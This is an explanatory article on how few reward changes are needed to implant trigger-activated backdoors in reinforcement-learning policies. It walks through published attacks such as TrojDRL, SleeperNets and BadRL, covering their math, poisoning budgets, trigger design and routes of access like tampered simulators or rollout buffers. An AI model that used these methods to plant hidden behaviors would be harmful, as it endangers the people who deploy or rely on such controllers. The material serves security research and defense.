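# How Few Reward Changes Can Implant a Triggered Behavior in a Reinforcement-Learning Policy

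## What does it mean to implant a triggered behavior through rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards later. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a policy learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. Anyone who can tamper with the rewards during training can try to implant a backdoor.

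*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) first demonstrated this kind of attack on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks make the decisions. Since then, reported tampering rates have ranged from the 0.0006% of training steps that *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) reached on a Bitcoin trading task to the 10% that *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) allowed on a simulated highway merge. These rates differ by a factor of more than 16,000, partly because the tasks and methods differ and partly because the figures measure different things.

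### A controller that learns in a simulator

Suppose an engineer trains a controller for a small delivery cart in a simulated warehouse (the cart and all its numbers are invented). Ten times a second, the simulator describes the situation, or state $s$, to the controller through a camera image and the cart's speed. The controller returns an action $a$, which is forward, left, right or brake. The simulator then moves the cart, and a piece of code gives a reward $r$, such as +1 for each metre gained toward the loading dock and −20 for a collision. Each such exchange is a step, and each trip, which ends at the dock or in a crash, is an episode. A training run contains millions of steps across many episodes. The controller receives only an observation of the state, so an attacker can alter the camera image without changing the warehouse.

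The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of choosing each action in each state. Training shifts these probabilities toward a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones at a discount:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now, and an endless reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. If an attacker adds a single bonus of 1 for a bad action, that bonus must therefore outweigh all the discounted future reward the policy would lose by taking the action.

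The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the policy. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ now and follows the policy from then on. The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice.

Say the cart is rolling toward a shelf, braking has an action value of 8, and driving forward has an action value of −5. If the current policy brakes with 90% probability and drives forward otherwise, the value of the state is $0.9\times 8+0.1\times(-5)=6.7$. Braking then has an advantage of 1.3, and driving forward has an advantage of −11.7. Actor-critic algorithms, the family that Kiourti and colleagues attacked, weight each update by the advantage, so braking becomes more likely and driving forward less likely. The value gap, meaning the future reward lost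 by driving forward instead of taking the best action, is 13. An attacker who wants the cart to drive forward has to reverse that gap. Changing the rewards is an obvious way to do this, because the update doesn't check whether recorded rewards have been tampered with.

### The two goals of a backdoor

The attacker chooses a trigger and a target action $a^{+}$. For the cart, let the trigger be a 3×3 patch of bright pixels in a corner of the camera image, and let the target action be forward. Write $\delta(s)$ for the state $s$ with the trigger stamped on it, a triggered state. For images the stamp is a plain overlay, which Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write as

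$$\delta(s)=(1-m)\circ s+m\circ\Delta$$

Here the mask $m$ equals 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the new pixel values, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch, from sequential ones, such as a particular sequence of actions over four consecutive steps.

One goal of the attacker is that the policy takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. The attack success rate (ASR) measures this:

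$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi^{+})=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^{+}(\delta(s),a^{+})\right]$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the backdoored policy and the average runs over ordinary states. To estimate it, Rathbun and colleagues let the policy play through a clean episode, stamped the trigger on every observation in it, and computed the probability of the target action.

The other goal is an unharmed clean return, the return that the backdoored policy earns when no trigger is around:

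$$\text{clean return}(\pi^{+})=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V^{M}_{\pi^{+}}(s_0)\right]$$

$M$ stands for the original task, free of triggers and altered rewards, and $s_0$ for the state in which an episode starts. The yardstick is a policy $\pi$ that the same algorithm produces without tampering, and the attacker tries to keep the difference between the two small across states:

$$\min_{\pi^{+}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\left|V^{M}_{\pi^{+}}(s)-V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\right|\right]$$

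Each goal is easy to meet alone. A cart that always drives forward has an ASR of 100% but crashes on its first trip, and an untampered cart has a perfect clean return but no backdoor. A policy with an ASR of 99% and a clean return of 98, compared with 100 for an untampered policy, would meet both goals and look competent to an engineer watching it drive.

Kiourti and colleagues state the aim a little differently. Their attacker wants the trigger to cause the largest possible loss of reward, and they add the control condition that a normally trained policy should do about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, a patch that merely confuses the camera could be mistaken for a learned backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues took similar care in choosing a trigger for the Bitcoin trading task in *SleeperNets*. They added a new yes-or-no input instead of altering the prices, because a changed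 price might have made the target action the right trade.

The ASR averages over states, so a state in which driving forward is harmless counts as much as one in which it causes a collision. It also suits only tasks with a small set of actions. A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, and no policy will match the target value exactly. For such tasks, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the target action and the action the policy takes. An ASR of 100% in a video game therefore can't be compared directly with a small average error on a robot.

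### Attacks with other aims

Much of the theory about tampered rewards concerns policy replacement, in which the attacker uses no trigger and wants to change what the policy does in ordinary states. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who picks a target policy and alters the rewards, or the environment's transitions between states, until that policy is the best one available. The attacker in Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wants only to make the learned policy perform as badly as possible. Applied to the cart, such an attack would produce a controller that fails on every trip, and the engineer would probably not deploy it.

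Budgets from this literature do not carry over directly to backdoors. Someone who wants to replace a policy competes with honest rewards in states the learner visits often, whereas a backdoor attacker changes rewards in triggered states. Ideally, these states never occur in honest training, so the attacker can control every reward the learner receives there. The separation is less complete in a neural network, which responds similarly to nearly identical images until it is trained to distinguish them.

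Evasion attacks target a policy that was trained without tampering. The attacker computes small distortions of the observations that push the policy into bad actions, and often has to repeat the computation for each new observation. A backdoor attack shifts the work to training, so afterwards the attacker only has to show the policy the trigger. InfrectroRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, falls between the two. It edits a trained network's weights directly so that the network responds to a trigger. The resulting policy behaves like a backdoored one, but the attack changes no rewards, so it provides no evidence on how many reward changes a backdoor needs.

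### What the attacker can reach, and when

Each training step produces an observation, an action and a reward, and attacks differ in which of these they alter. A backdoor attacker must at least get the trigger into some observations. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who alters observations and rewards, from a strong one, who can also replace the action. In their account, the weak attacker has tampered with the training environment, while the strong one runs the training for the victim, as a cloud provider might. If the strong attacker replaces the policy's chosen action with driving forward, the cart actually drives forward.

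Attackers also differ in when they act. In an inner-loop attack, the attacker tampers during the episode. They see the current observation, decide whether to stamp the trigger on it, wait for the policy's action and set the reward immediately, without knowing whether the cart will crash twenty steps later. In an outer-loop attack, which Rathbun and colleagues introduced with *SleeperNets*, the attacker lets the episode finish and then edits the stored record before the learning algorithm uses it. The attacker then knows the outcome of every step and can use it to choose which steps to change and what rewards to set. The cart drives using clean images, and the trigger appears only in the edited record.

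Two later attacks by the same group do not rely on rewards alone. Q-Incept, from the work on adversarial inception, rewrites some actions in the stored record, so that it shows "forward" where the cart braked. Daze, from the work on untrusted simulators, leaves rewards unchanged and interferes with how the simulator carries out actions.

| Attack | Reward | Observation | Action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
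| TrojDRL, weak attacker | altered | trigger added | left alone | inner loop |
| TrojDRL, strong attacker | altered | trigger added | forced during the episode | inner loop |
| SleeperNets | altered | trigger added | left alone | outer loop |
| Q-Incept | altered within the task's normal range | trigger added | rewritten in the stored record | outer loop |
| Daze | neither read nor altered | trigger added | overridden inside the simulator | inner loop |

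In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues held that an outer-loop attack needs the same access as an inner-loop attack, since both assume an intruder on the training machine. By 2026, Rathbun and colleagues considered the outer-loop attack more invasive because it often requires malware that can reach the machine's memory, whereas a malicious simulator is enough for an inner-loop attack. Vyas and colleagues showed a more ordinary route by hiding an attack called TrojanentRL in the rollout buffer, the library component that holds the collected steps until the next update. Engineers seldom inspect or change such components, because small edits to them can spoil training. The buffer's code already handles the stored data, so the attacker only needs to get an engineer to install it.

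Rewards are similarly exposed because software produces them. In some setups the simulator issues rewards, so whoever supplies it controls them. In others, the engineer's own code computes them. Rathbun and colleagues note that the robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, leaving other code to compute the reward. A tampered simulator of this kind has neither read access to the reward (the ability to observe it) nor write access (the ability to change it), so an attacker who wants to alter rewards needs access to the reward code.

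Language models now write some of the reward code that people used to write by hand. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, a system in which a language model reads an environment's source code, writes a reward function and revises it using training statistics. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model definitions of a robot arm, an object and a goal position, and prompts it to write a Python function that scores progress. Neither work involves an attack, but both show that reward code can be a generated file, which an engineer may run without reading line by line. Xu and colleagues add that where rewards come from human ratings, a user can submit false ratings.

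### What "few" can mean

Suppose the engineer's training run lasts 10 million steps and the attacker alters the reward on 0.01% of them, or 1,000 steps. If the attacker shifts each of these rewards by 2, the total change is 2,000. Let $\Delta_t$ be the altered reward minus the true reward at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps in the run. The example contains four separate measures of the amount of tampering.

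| Measure | Formula | The cart |
|---|---|---|
| Number of altered steps | $C=\sum_t \mathbb{1}[\Delta_t\neq 0]$ | 1,000 |
| Poisoning rate | $C/T$ | 0.01% |
| Largest reward change on a step | $B=\max_t\lvert\Delta_t\rvert$ | 2 |
| Total reward change | $\sum_t\lvert\Delta_t\rvert$ | 2,000 |

A poisoning budget may cap any one of these. Xu and colleagues limit the number of altered steps and the largest change on a step, and in their experiments they also limit the total within an episode. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, count the total. Rakhsha and colleagues use the largest single change when the attacker rewrites the reward function once, before the learner plans with it, and the running total when the attacker intervenes while the learner is exploring, because the changes then add up with every altered step.

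The measures can move in opposite directions. The attacker could reach the same total of 2,000 by changing the reward by 20 on 100 steps or by 0.1 on 20,000 steps. The first plan alters a tiny share of steps, but a simple check for out-of-range rewards would expose it. The second keeps rewards within their normal range but alters twenty times as many steps as the original plan.

Many attacks use static reward poisoning, which sets the reward on every triggered step to $+c$ if the policy took the target action and $-c$ if it did not. The size of each change therefore depends on the true reward as well as on $c$. With $c=1$, a reward set to −1 has changed by 2 if the true reward was +1, and has not changed if the true reward was already −1. Calculating the total change from a published value of $c$ therefore requires the true rewards on those steps.

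Two attacks with the same poisoning rate may alter very different amounts of training data. In backdoor papers, the rate usually counts the steps that carry the trigger, but other steps may have altered rewards too. The SleeperNets algorithm changes the reward on each triggered step and then adjusts the reward on the step before it, so that the tampering does not distort the value of ordinary states. At a rate of 0.01%, the cart's 1,000 triggered steps could involve up to 2,000 altered rewards, along with 1,000 altered images. Q-Incept also adjusts the preceding reward, and it changes some of the actions.

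A rate also means little without the length of training. Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million steps, or 0.025%. In a run of 10 million steps, that rate would be 2,500 steps, while 20,000 steps would be 0.2%. A network probably needs some minimum number of examples to learn a trigger. If so, a longer run lowers the percentage without reducing the number of steps the attacker must alter. Theorists of policy replacement avoid this problem by asking how the total change to the rewards grows with training. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable only if this total can grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. An attack that alters a constant percentage of rewards by a constant amount would fail that test, however small the percentage.

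The lowest published rates also assume that the attacker can track the ASR during training. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 0.03% of steps on the Atari game Breakout and 0.005% on the Bitcoin trading task, and suspended the tampering whenever the ASR was 100%. The poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task, roughly a thirtieth and an eighth of the budgets.

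An attack's tampering rate late in training can understate how much tampering it took to implant the backdoor. If the cart's attacker tampers with 0.03% of the first million steps (300 steps) and 0.001% of the remaining nine million (90 steps), the total is 390 steps, or 0.0039% of the whole run. That is nearly four times the rate at the end of training.

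## How can a reward change on a few marked steps teach a new action?

An actor-critic learner makes an action more likely when its result is better than the learner estimated. TrojDRL, an attack by Kiourti and colleagues, exploits this on a small number of marked steps. On those steps, the attacker stamps a patch on the observation, rewards one action and punishes all the others. Training runs as normal on the remaining steps.

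### What happens on a marked step

Kiourti and colleagues attacked policies that play Atari video games from images of the screen. Their trigger was a 3×3 grey square in the top left corner, a part of the image that should not matter for play. They trained the policies with the actor-critic code that Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017) released with *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This code shrinks each frame to 84×84 pixels, and a 3×3 square covers about 0.13% of that area.

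The attacker decides before training which steps to mark. If 20,000 marked steps are spread evenly over a run of 80 million, one step in 4,000 is marked. At each marked step, the attacker stamps the square on the image, and the policy chooses an action from the stamped image. A strong attacker then replaces that action, alternating between the target action and some other action from one marked step to the next. A weak attacker does not change the policy's action. The game carries out the action, and the attacker overwrites the reward with +1 if it was the target action and −1 if it was not.

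Unaltered rewards in these experiments lie between −1 and 1, so the altered ones do not stand out by their size. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, most steps earn a reward of 0, so overwriting a reward usually changes it by 1. These changes add up to roughly 20,000 over the whole run.

### From an altered reward to a changed policy

The code of Clemente and colleagues plays 32 games in parallel and updates the network after every five steps in each. For the step at time $t$, it estimates the advantage as

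$$A_t=G_t^{(n)}+\gamma^{n}V(s_{t+n})-V(s_t)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps left in the block of five, and $G_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted sum of the rewards on those steps, starting with $r_t$. The first two terms measure what followed the action. The last term is the prediction of the critic, the part of the network that estimates values. The update then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely.

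On a marked step, the altered reward enters this formula as $r_t$. Suppose for the moment that the action makes no difference to what happens afterwards, so that only the altered reward separates good actions from bad ones. If the policy takes the target action with probability $p$ in triggered states, the average reward there is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Once the critic has learned that average, the advantages are

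$$A(a^{+})=1-(2p-1)=2(1-p),\qquad A(\text{any other action})=-1-(2p-1)=-2p$$

With four equally likely actions, $p$ is 0.25, so the target action has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5. At $p=0.9$, these advantages are 0.2 and −1.8. The target action's advantage stays positive until the policy takes it every time, so marked steps keep pushing the policy toward it throughout training.

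The penalty on the other actions is essential. If a strong attacker always forced the target action on marked steps and always gave a reward of +1, the critic would soon predict +1 in every triggered state. The advantage would then shrink to zero, and the policy would not learn which action to take. Kiourti and colleagues similarly argue that if a triggered state has a high value, every action in it looks like a good decision. Their attack on Breakout failed when they gave the bonus without the penalty. A weak attacker would get some separation between the target action and the rest from a bonus alone, because the other actions would keep their original rewards. But those are mostly 0, so the difference would be about 1 instead of 2.

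Kiourti and colleagues also used this effect in an untargeted attack, where the attacker has no preferred action and only wants the policy to play badly when the trigger appears. Having no single target action also helps the attack get past defenses that assume one. On marked steps, they replaced the policy's choice with a random action and set the reward to +1 regardless of the action. All actions then looked equally good, and the trained policy acted almost at random when the square appeared. This took between 80,000 and 320,000 marked steps, depending on the game, or 4 to 16 times as many as the targeted attack. The untargeted attack probably needs more because its updates push toward different actions and partly cancel.

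### When the target action becomes the best one

In most tasks the action does affect what happens next, and the altered reward has to compete with that. Take a single marked step in state $s$, with rewards of $+c$ and $-c$, and assume the trigger is gone by the next step. Let $s'_{+}$ be the state that follows the target action and $s'_{*}$ the state that follows the best of the other actions. The action values in the triggered state are

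$$Q(\delta(s),a^{+})=c+\gamma V(s'_{+}),\qquad Q(\delta(s),a^{*})=-c+\gamma V(s'_{*})$$

The target action is optimal when its value is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

$$2c>\gamma\left[V(s'_{*})-V(s'_{+})\right]$$

If the next state is random, expected next-state values replace $V(s'_{*})$ and $V(s'_{+})$. The factor of 2 appears because the penalty lowers the reward for the other actions by as much as the bonus raises the reward for the target action.

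In the delivery cart example, suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the target action is "forward" and $c=1$. In an open aisle, turning left leads to a state worth 9, and driving forward leads to a state worth 7.5. The condition holds because its right-hand side is $0.99\times1.5=1.485$, which is less than 2. In the triggered state, driving forward is worth $1+7.425=8.425$, and turning left is worth $-1+8.91=7.91$.

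With the cart in front of the shelf, braking had an action value of 8 and driving forward had −5. If neither action earns an immediate reward, these are the discounted values of the next states, and the right-hand side is 13. With $c=1$, driving forward is worth −4 and braking is worth 7, so the condition fails. The attacker would need $c$ above 6.5.

The altered reward replaces the original one, so the attacker does not have to offset a penalty that falls on the marked step itself. Suppose the cart is already touching the shelf, so that driving forward causes an immediate crash, which gives a reward of −20 and ends the trip. The true value gap is $8-(-20)=28$. In the altered record, however, the −20 has become $+c$ and no later rewards follow, so the attacker only needs $2c>8$. If the crash came one step later, the −20 would be part of $V(s'_{+})$ and the attacker would have to offset it.

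This helps explain why rewards of ±1 were enough for Atari. In Breakout, the ball takes about 20 steps to return to the paddle after each bounce, so a policy that makes one wrong move usually has time to correct it. The state after a wrong move is therefore worth nearly as much as the state after the right one. Once the policy is in use, the attacker can show the trigger for 20 steps in a row, and by then the paddle is in the wrong place. A reward that outweighs one small mistake can thus produce a policy that repeats that mistake until it loses.

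Rathbun and colleagues similarly suggest that most attacks succeeded in their Bitcoin trading task because the policy can reverse a bad position the next day. Their highway task was the hardest for attacks with fixed rewards, and they think this is because one wrong merge can cause a collision.

The condition applies only to isolated marked steps. If the trigger can still be present on the next step, the next state's value also includes altered rewards, which grow with $c$. Rathbun and colleagues proved that in this case, on some tasks, no fixed $c$ is large enough.

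### What size does and what rate does

The condition depends on the discount factor, the values of two states and $c$, but not on the poisoning rate. The size of the reward change determines whether the target action is the best one in a triggered state, while the rate determines whether the learner sees enough triggered states to learn this. If $c$ is too small, a higher rate does not help, because the extra samples are just more evidence that another action is better. If $c$ is large enough but too few steps are marked, the network never learns the target action even though it is optimal.

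Rathbun and colleagues varied $c$ and the budget separately on Highway Merge, a driving simulation in which the car should move left to make room for a vehicle entering the road. They used TrojDRL without forced actions, and the target action was to merge right. With a budget of 0.5% of steps, raising $c$ from 10 to 40 increased the ASR from 4% to 57%, but raising it to 50 did not increase the ASR further. With $c$ fixed at 40, a larger budget raised the ASR much further.

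| Budget, as a share of steps ($c=40$) | ASR | Clean return, relative to an untampered policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.25% | 5.0% | 97.1% |
| 0.5% | 57.2% | 88.7% |
| 1% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| 2.5% | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 64.8% |

This pattern is consistent with the learner having too few samples once $c$ reached 40. The evidence is weak, though, because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation in ASR of 29 percentage points at a budget of 0.5% and $c=40$. Size and rate are also not fully separate in a neural network, because a larger $c$ produces larger advantages and so larger updates, which can partly make up for a shortage of marked steps.

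The timing of the marked steps also matters. Kiourti and colleagues found that on Breakout, placing all 20,000 together at the start, middle or end of training failed, while spreading the same number evenly across the run succeeded. They do not say whether they kept the default settings of the code they used, but those settings suggest a reason. With 32 games and five steps per game, each update uses 160 steps, so a run of 80 million steps has 500,000 updates. The marked steps influence 20,000 of those updates when spread evenly, but only 125 when placed together.

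During those 125 updates, every image contains the grey square, so the network gets no practice telling triggered images from ordinary ones. If the updates come early, tens of millions of unpoisoned steps follow and can overwrite whatever the network learned. At the end of training, no later steps remain to overwrite it, and the attack probably failed because 125 updates were too few to change a settled policy.

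### Why ordinary play survives

The backdoor has to leave the policy's normal behavior intact, and a rare, distinctive trigger makes this fairly easy. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a simpler problem that shows why. A classifier learns to predict whether the label of an input $x$ is 0 or 1. The attacker takes a share $\rho$ of the training inputs, shifts each by a fixed trigger $\eta$ and labels them all 0. Let $\nu(x)$ be how common the input $x$ is in honest data, and $f(x)$ the honest probability that its label is 1. Given unlimited data, the best prediction on the mixture is

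$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\nu(x)\,f(x)}{(1-\rho)\,\nu(x)+\rho\,\nu(x-\eta)}$$

For an ordinary input that never results from adding the trigger, $\nu(x-\eta)$ is 0 and the prediction equals $f(x)$, whatever the poisoning rate. For a triggered input that never occurs in honest data, $\nu(x)$ is 0, so the prediction is 0 at any nonzero poisoning rate. If the two kinds of input don't overlap, the classifier can learn both behaviors perfectly.

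The lower the poisoning rate, the rarer the trigger has to be in honest data. Suppose the grey square turned up by chance in one of every 4,000 honest frames. At a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a learner would see about as many honest examples of the square as altered ones, and the honest examples would weaken the association the attacker is trying to teach. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their reinforcement-learning proofs that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task, but they note that attacks can still work in practice if such states are rare enough.

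Wang and colleagues also find that, for a given strength, the best trigger shifts inputs in the direction where honest data thin out fastest. If honest data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift can work. A corner of the screen that always shows the same color is close to this case. But with limited data, the strength of the trigger still matters.

A trigger that occurs naturally in the task's environment loses some of this advantage. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) tested such triggers in grid navigation and robot control tasks. They found that these triggers can take more effort to implant and be harder for models to learn, though basic poisoning still worked. An attacker might choose a natural trigger anyway because it is easier to produce once the policy is in use.

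Even with a distinctive trigger, the tampering affects some ordinary states. The code of Clemente and colleagues computes returns over five-step blocks, so an altered reward also changes the returns of the earlier steps in its block, two on average. With 20,000 marked steps, this distorts the returns of about 40,000 ordinary ones, or 0.05% of the run. Most of these errors cancel when a strong attacker alternates between +1 and −1. But the distortion grows with the poisoning rate, as does the share of each update that goes to the backdoor. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 1 million states on Breakout, or 1.25% of the run, the policy failed to learn the game. They put the limit at around 1%.

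### What TrojDRL achieved on Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues implanted targeted backdoors in policies for five Atari games using 20,000 marked steps per run, or 0.025% of all steps. The policies took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present and otherwise played about as well as normal ones. Fewer marked steps might also work, and Kiourti and colleagues planned to look for ways to reduce the number.

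Another measure was time to failure, the number of consecutive observations that must carry the trigger before the player loses a life. On Breakout, the backdoored policies failed after an average of 24 to 27 observations, compared with 822 for a normal policy shown the same grey square. The ball takes about 20 observations between bounces, so the backdoored policies typically missed it the first or second time it came down. The table gives the average for each of the five games.

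| Game | Backdoor trained with forced actions | Backdoor trained without forced actions | Normal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 822 |
| Q*bert | 34 | 35 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 664 |

Time to failure understates the damage in Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a building. The backdoored policies survived for hundreds of states but scored nothing, while the normal policy averaged 13,870 points before losing a life.

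Forcing actions made little difference in most of these games. The variants with and without forced actions both used 20,000 states and produced the target action almost every time. The largest gaps were in Space Invaders, where the policy trained without forced actions lasted nearly twice as long, and in Q*bert, where it scored 658 points before failing, compared with 70 for the policy trained with them. The normal Q*bert policy scored 7,890.

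Rathbun and colleagues later showed why forced actions are of limited help. In their example, the target action ends the episode immediately, and the alternative earns a reward of 1 on every later step. If the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1, the target action is worth at most 1, while the alternative is worth 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. Forcing the target action changes how often the learner tries it but leaves both values unchanged.

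How often the learner tries the target action still matters when marked steps are scarce. If a policy takes the target action in 1% of triggered states and that share stays the same, then without forcing it would receive the +1 reward on only about 200 of 20,000 marked steps. The other steps would teach it little, because once the critic predicts nearly −1, another −1 has an advantage of only −0.02. A strong attacker who forces the target action on every other marked step would give the learner 10,000 examples of it. In Atari, the unforced attack probably did well because marked steps began early, when the policy was still trying every action. The code of Clemente and colleagues also gives the policy a small bonus for varied choices, which would have prolonged that phase.

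The Breakout result also held under a different training algorithm. Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL without forced actions against proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, with a budget of 0.03% of steps. With $c=1$ and $c=5$, the ASR was 98.5% and 99.8% on Breakout, and 88.2% and 98.4% on Q*bert. They concluded that these two games are highly susceptible to backdoors and focused mostly on other tasks.

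TrojDRL's figure of 0.025% comes from favorable conditions. The networks were small convolutional ones, which Clemente and colleagues could train in less than a day on a single graphics card. The policies chose from a short list of actions, one wrong move rarely did lasting harm, and the trigger sat in a part of the screen that gameplay didn't change. Researchers have since moved on to physical machines. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using printed triggers.

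## Does picking the most damaging states reduce the number needed?

Kiourti and colleagues spread their marked steps evenly over training, regardless of what was happening in the game, so many of those steps must have fallen at moments when a wrong move did little harm. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed marking only the steps on which the target action would do the most damage. Their attack reached an ASR of 100% on four Atari games while altering 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of TrojDRL's rate. But BadRL also uses a different kind of trigger, and the evidence suggests that the trigger accounts for most of the reduction.

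### How BadRL chooses its steps

The attacker picks a target action and a source action, which is the move they want it to replace. In the Breakout example that Cui and colleagues give, the source action is moving right and the target action is staying still. A state counts as a targeted state only if a policy belonging to the attacker would take the source action there. For each targeted state, the attacker calculates an attack value:

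$$V_A(s)=Q^{*}(s,a^{*})-Q^{*}(s,a^{+})$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the best action, $a^{+}$ is the target action, and $Q^{*}$ is the value of an action if the policy plays optimally from then on. The attack value is therefore the gap in value between the two actions in the original task. In Breakout, it is low when the ball is far away, because a paddle that stays still for one step can still reach the ball in time, and high when the ball is about to land, because one lost step means a miss.

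The attacker keeps a list of the attack values of all targeted states so far, and poisons a new state only if its value is in the top $k$ percent. Suppose the source action for the delivery cart is braking, the target action is driving forward, and $k$ is 5. If the cart has encountered 200 states where it should brake, the next one has to rank among the 10 or so highest values. A state with a shelf directly ahead, with an attack value of 13, would probably qualify, but one with a shelf at the far end of the aisle would not, because the cart could brake a moment later and lose almost no reward.

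The attacker also checks the budget, poisoning a step only while the share of steps poisoned so far is below the limit. A limit of 0.003% allows about one altered step in every 33,333, so the check spreads the tampering across training, which Kiourti and colleagues had found to be necessary on Breakout.

### What happens on a chosen step

On a chosen step, the attacker adds the trigger, forces an action and overwrites the reward, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does. Cui and colleagues set the bonus to $\eta$, the smallest positive reward in each task, and the penalty to $-\eta$, instead of TrojDRL's ±1, to keep the altered rewards close to normal ones.

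They also tailored the trigger to the network, starting from a random pattern and adjusting it so that training on triggered states would change the network's parameters in much the same direction as training on ordinary states. Ordinary training is then meant to help maintain the backdoor. They argue that with a hand-made trigger, the network tends to lose the backdoor between poisoned steps, so the attacker has to poison more often.

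The small reward and the choice of states pull against each other. If neither action earns an immediate reward, the earlier condition for an isolated marked step becomes

$$2\eta>V_A(s)$$

The attacker chooses states with high attack values, but these are the states where a given bonus is least likely to make the target action the best one. The attack value is 13 for the cart in front of the shelf, so a smallest reward of 1 would be far too little. BadRL's high ASRs on Atari suggest that this was not an obstacle there, perhaps because missing a ball loses only one of several lives.

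### The existence theorem

Cui and colleagues prove that a policy meeting both goals of a backdoor exists if targeted states with the trigger added never occur in the ordinary task and each targeted state has a single best action. Without the second assumption, they prove a weaker result, in which the target action may only tie for best.

The proof constructs an altered task in which every targeted state carries the trigger, and in those states the target action and the best action swap effects and rewards. For example, when the cart is in front of the shelf, choosing "forward" has the effect and reward of braking. The best policy for the altered task therefore chooses "forward" in triggered states and acts as before in states that were never targeted.

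The theorem doesn't establish how few steps are enough. In the constructed task, the learner sees the trigger on every visit to a targeted state, whereas a BadRL attacker adds it on only a tiny share of those visits. The constructed task also swaps the effects of two actions, while the attacker adds a bonus and a penalty. So the theorem shows that the attacker's two goals are compatible, but it doesn't guarantee that rewards of $\pm\eta$ will achieve them.

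### Results on four Atari games

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL at the same poisoning rates, using five random seeds and 30 test episodes per seed. In the table, clean performance is the backdoored policy's score without the trigger, as a share of a normally trained policy's score.

| Game | Poisoning rate | ASR, BadRL | ASR, TrojDRL | Clean performance, BadRL | Clean performance, TrojDRL |
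|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Q*bert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 93.9% | 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 95.5% |

On Pong, TrojDRL did almost as well as BadRL, so BadRL's additions explain little of the low rate there. The difference is large on the other three games, although TrojDRL's results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points on Q*bert.

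These ASRs cover only the states in which the attacker showed the trigger during testing. A BadRL attacker shows it only in states with high attack values, which made up 0.47% of all states on Breakout and 4.9% on Space Invaders. The 100% figures therefore do not measure how the policies would respond to the trigger in other states.

Choosing states does have a clear benefit once the policy is in use: the attack can do more damage with fewer triggers. On Pong, where both attacks produced the target action almost every time, BadRL wiped out the policy's score with the trigger on 4.7% of states, while TrojDRL cut the score by 88% with the trigger on 12.5%. On Breakout, BadRL cut the score by 85% with the trigger on fewer than 0.5% of states.

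### How many steps is 0.003%?

The absolute number of altered steps is hard to work out because Cui and colleagues don't define a training step. Their published conference version reports an average ASR on Breakout of 76% after 10,000 training steps and 100% from 30,000 steps onward. If a training step were one move in the game, 0.003% of 30,000 would be 0.9 of a step. The budget check wouldn't have allowed a second alteration until step 33,334, so the attacker could have altered only one reward by step 30,000, which could hardly have been enough to implant a reliable backdoor.

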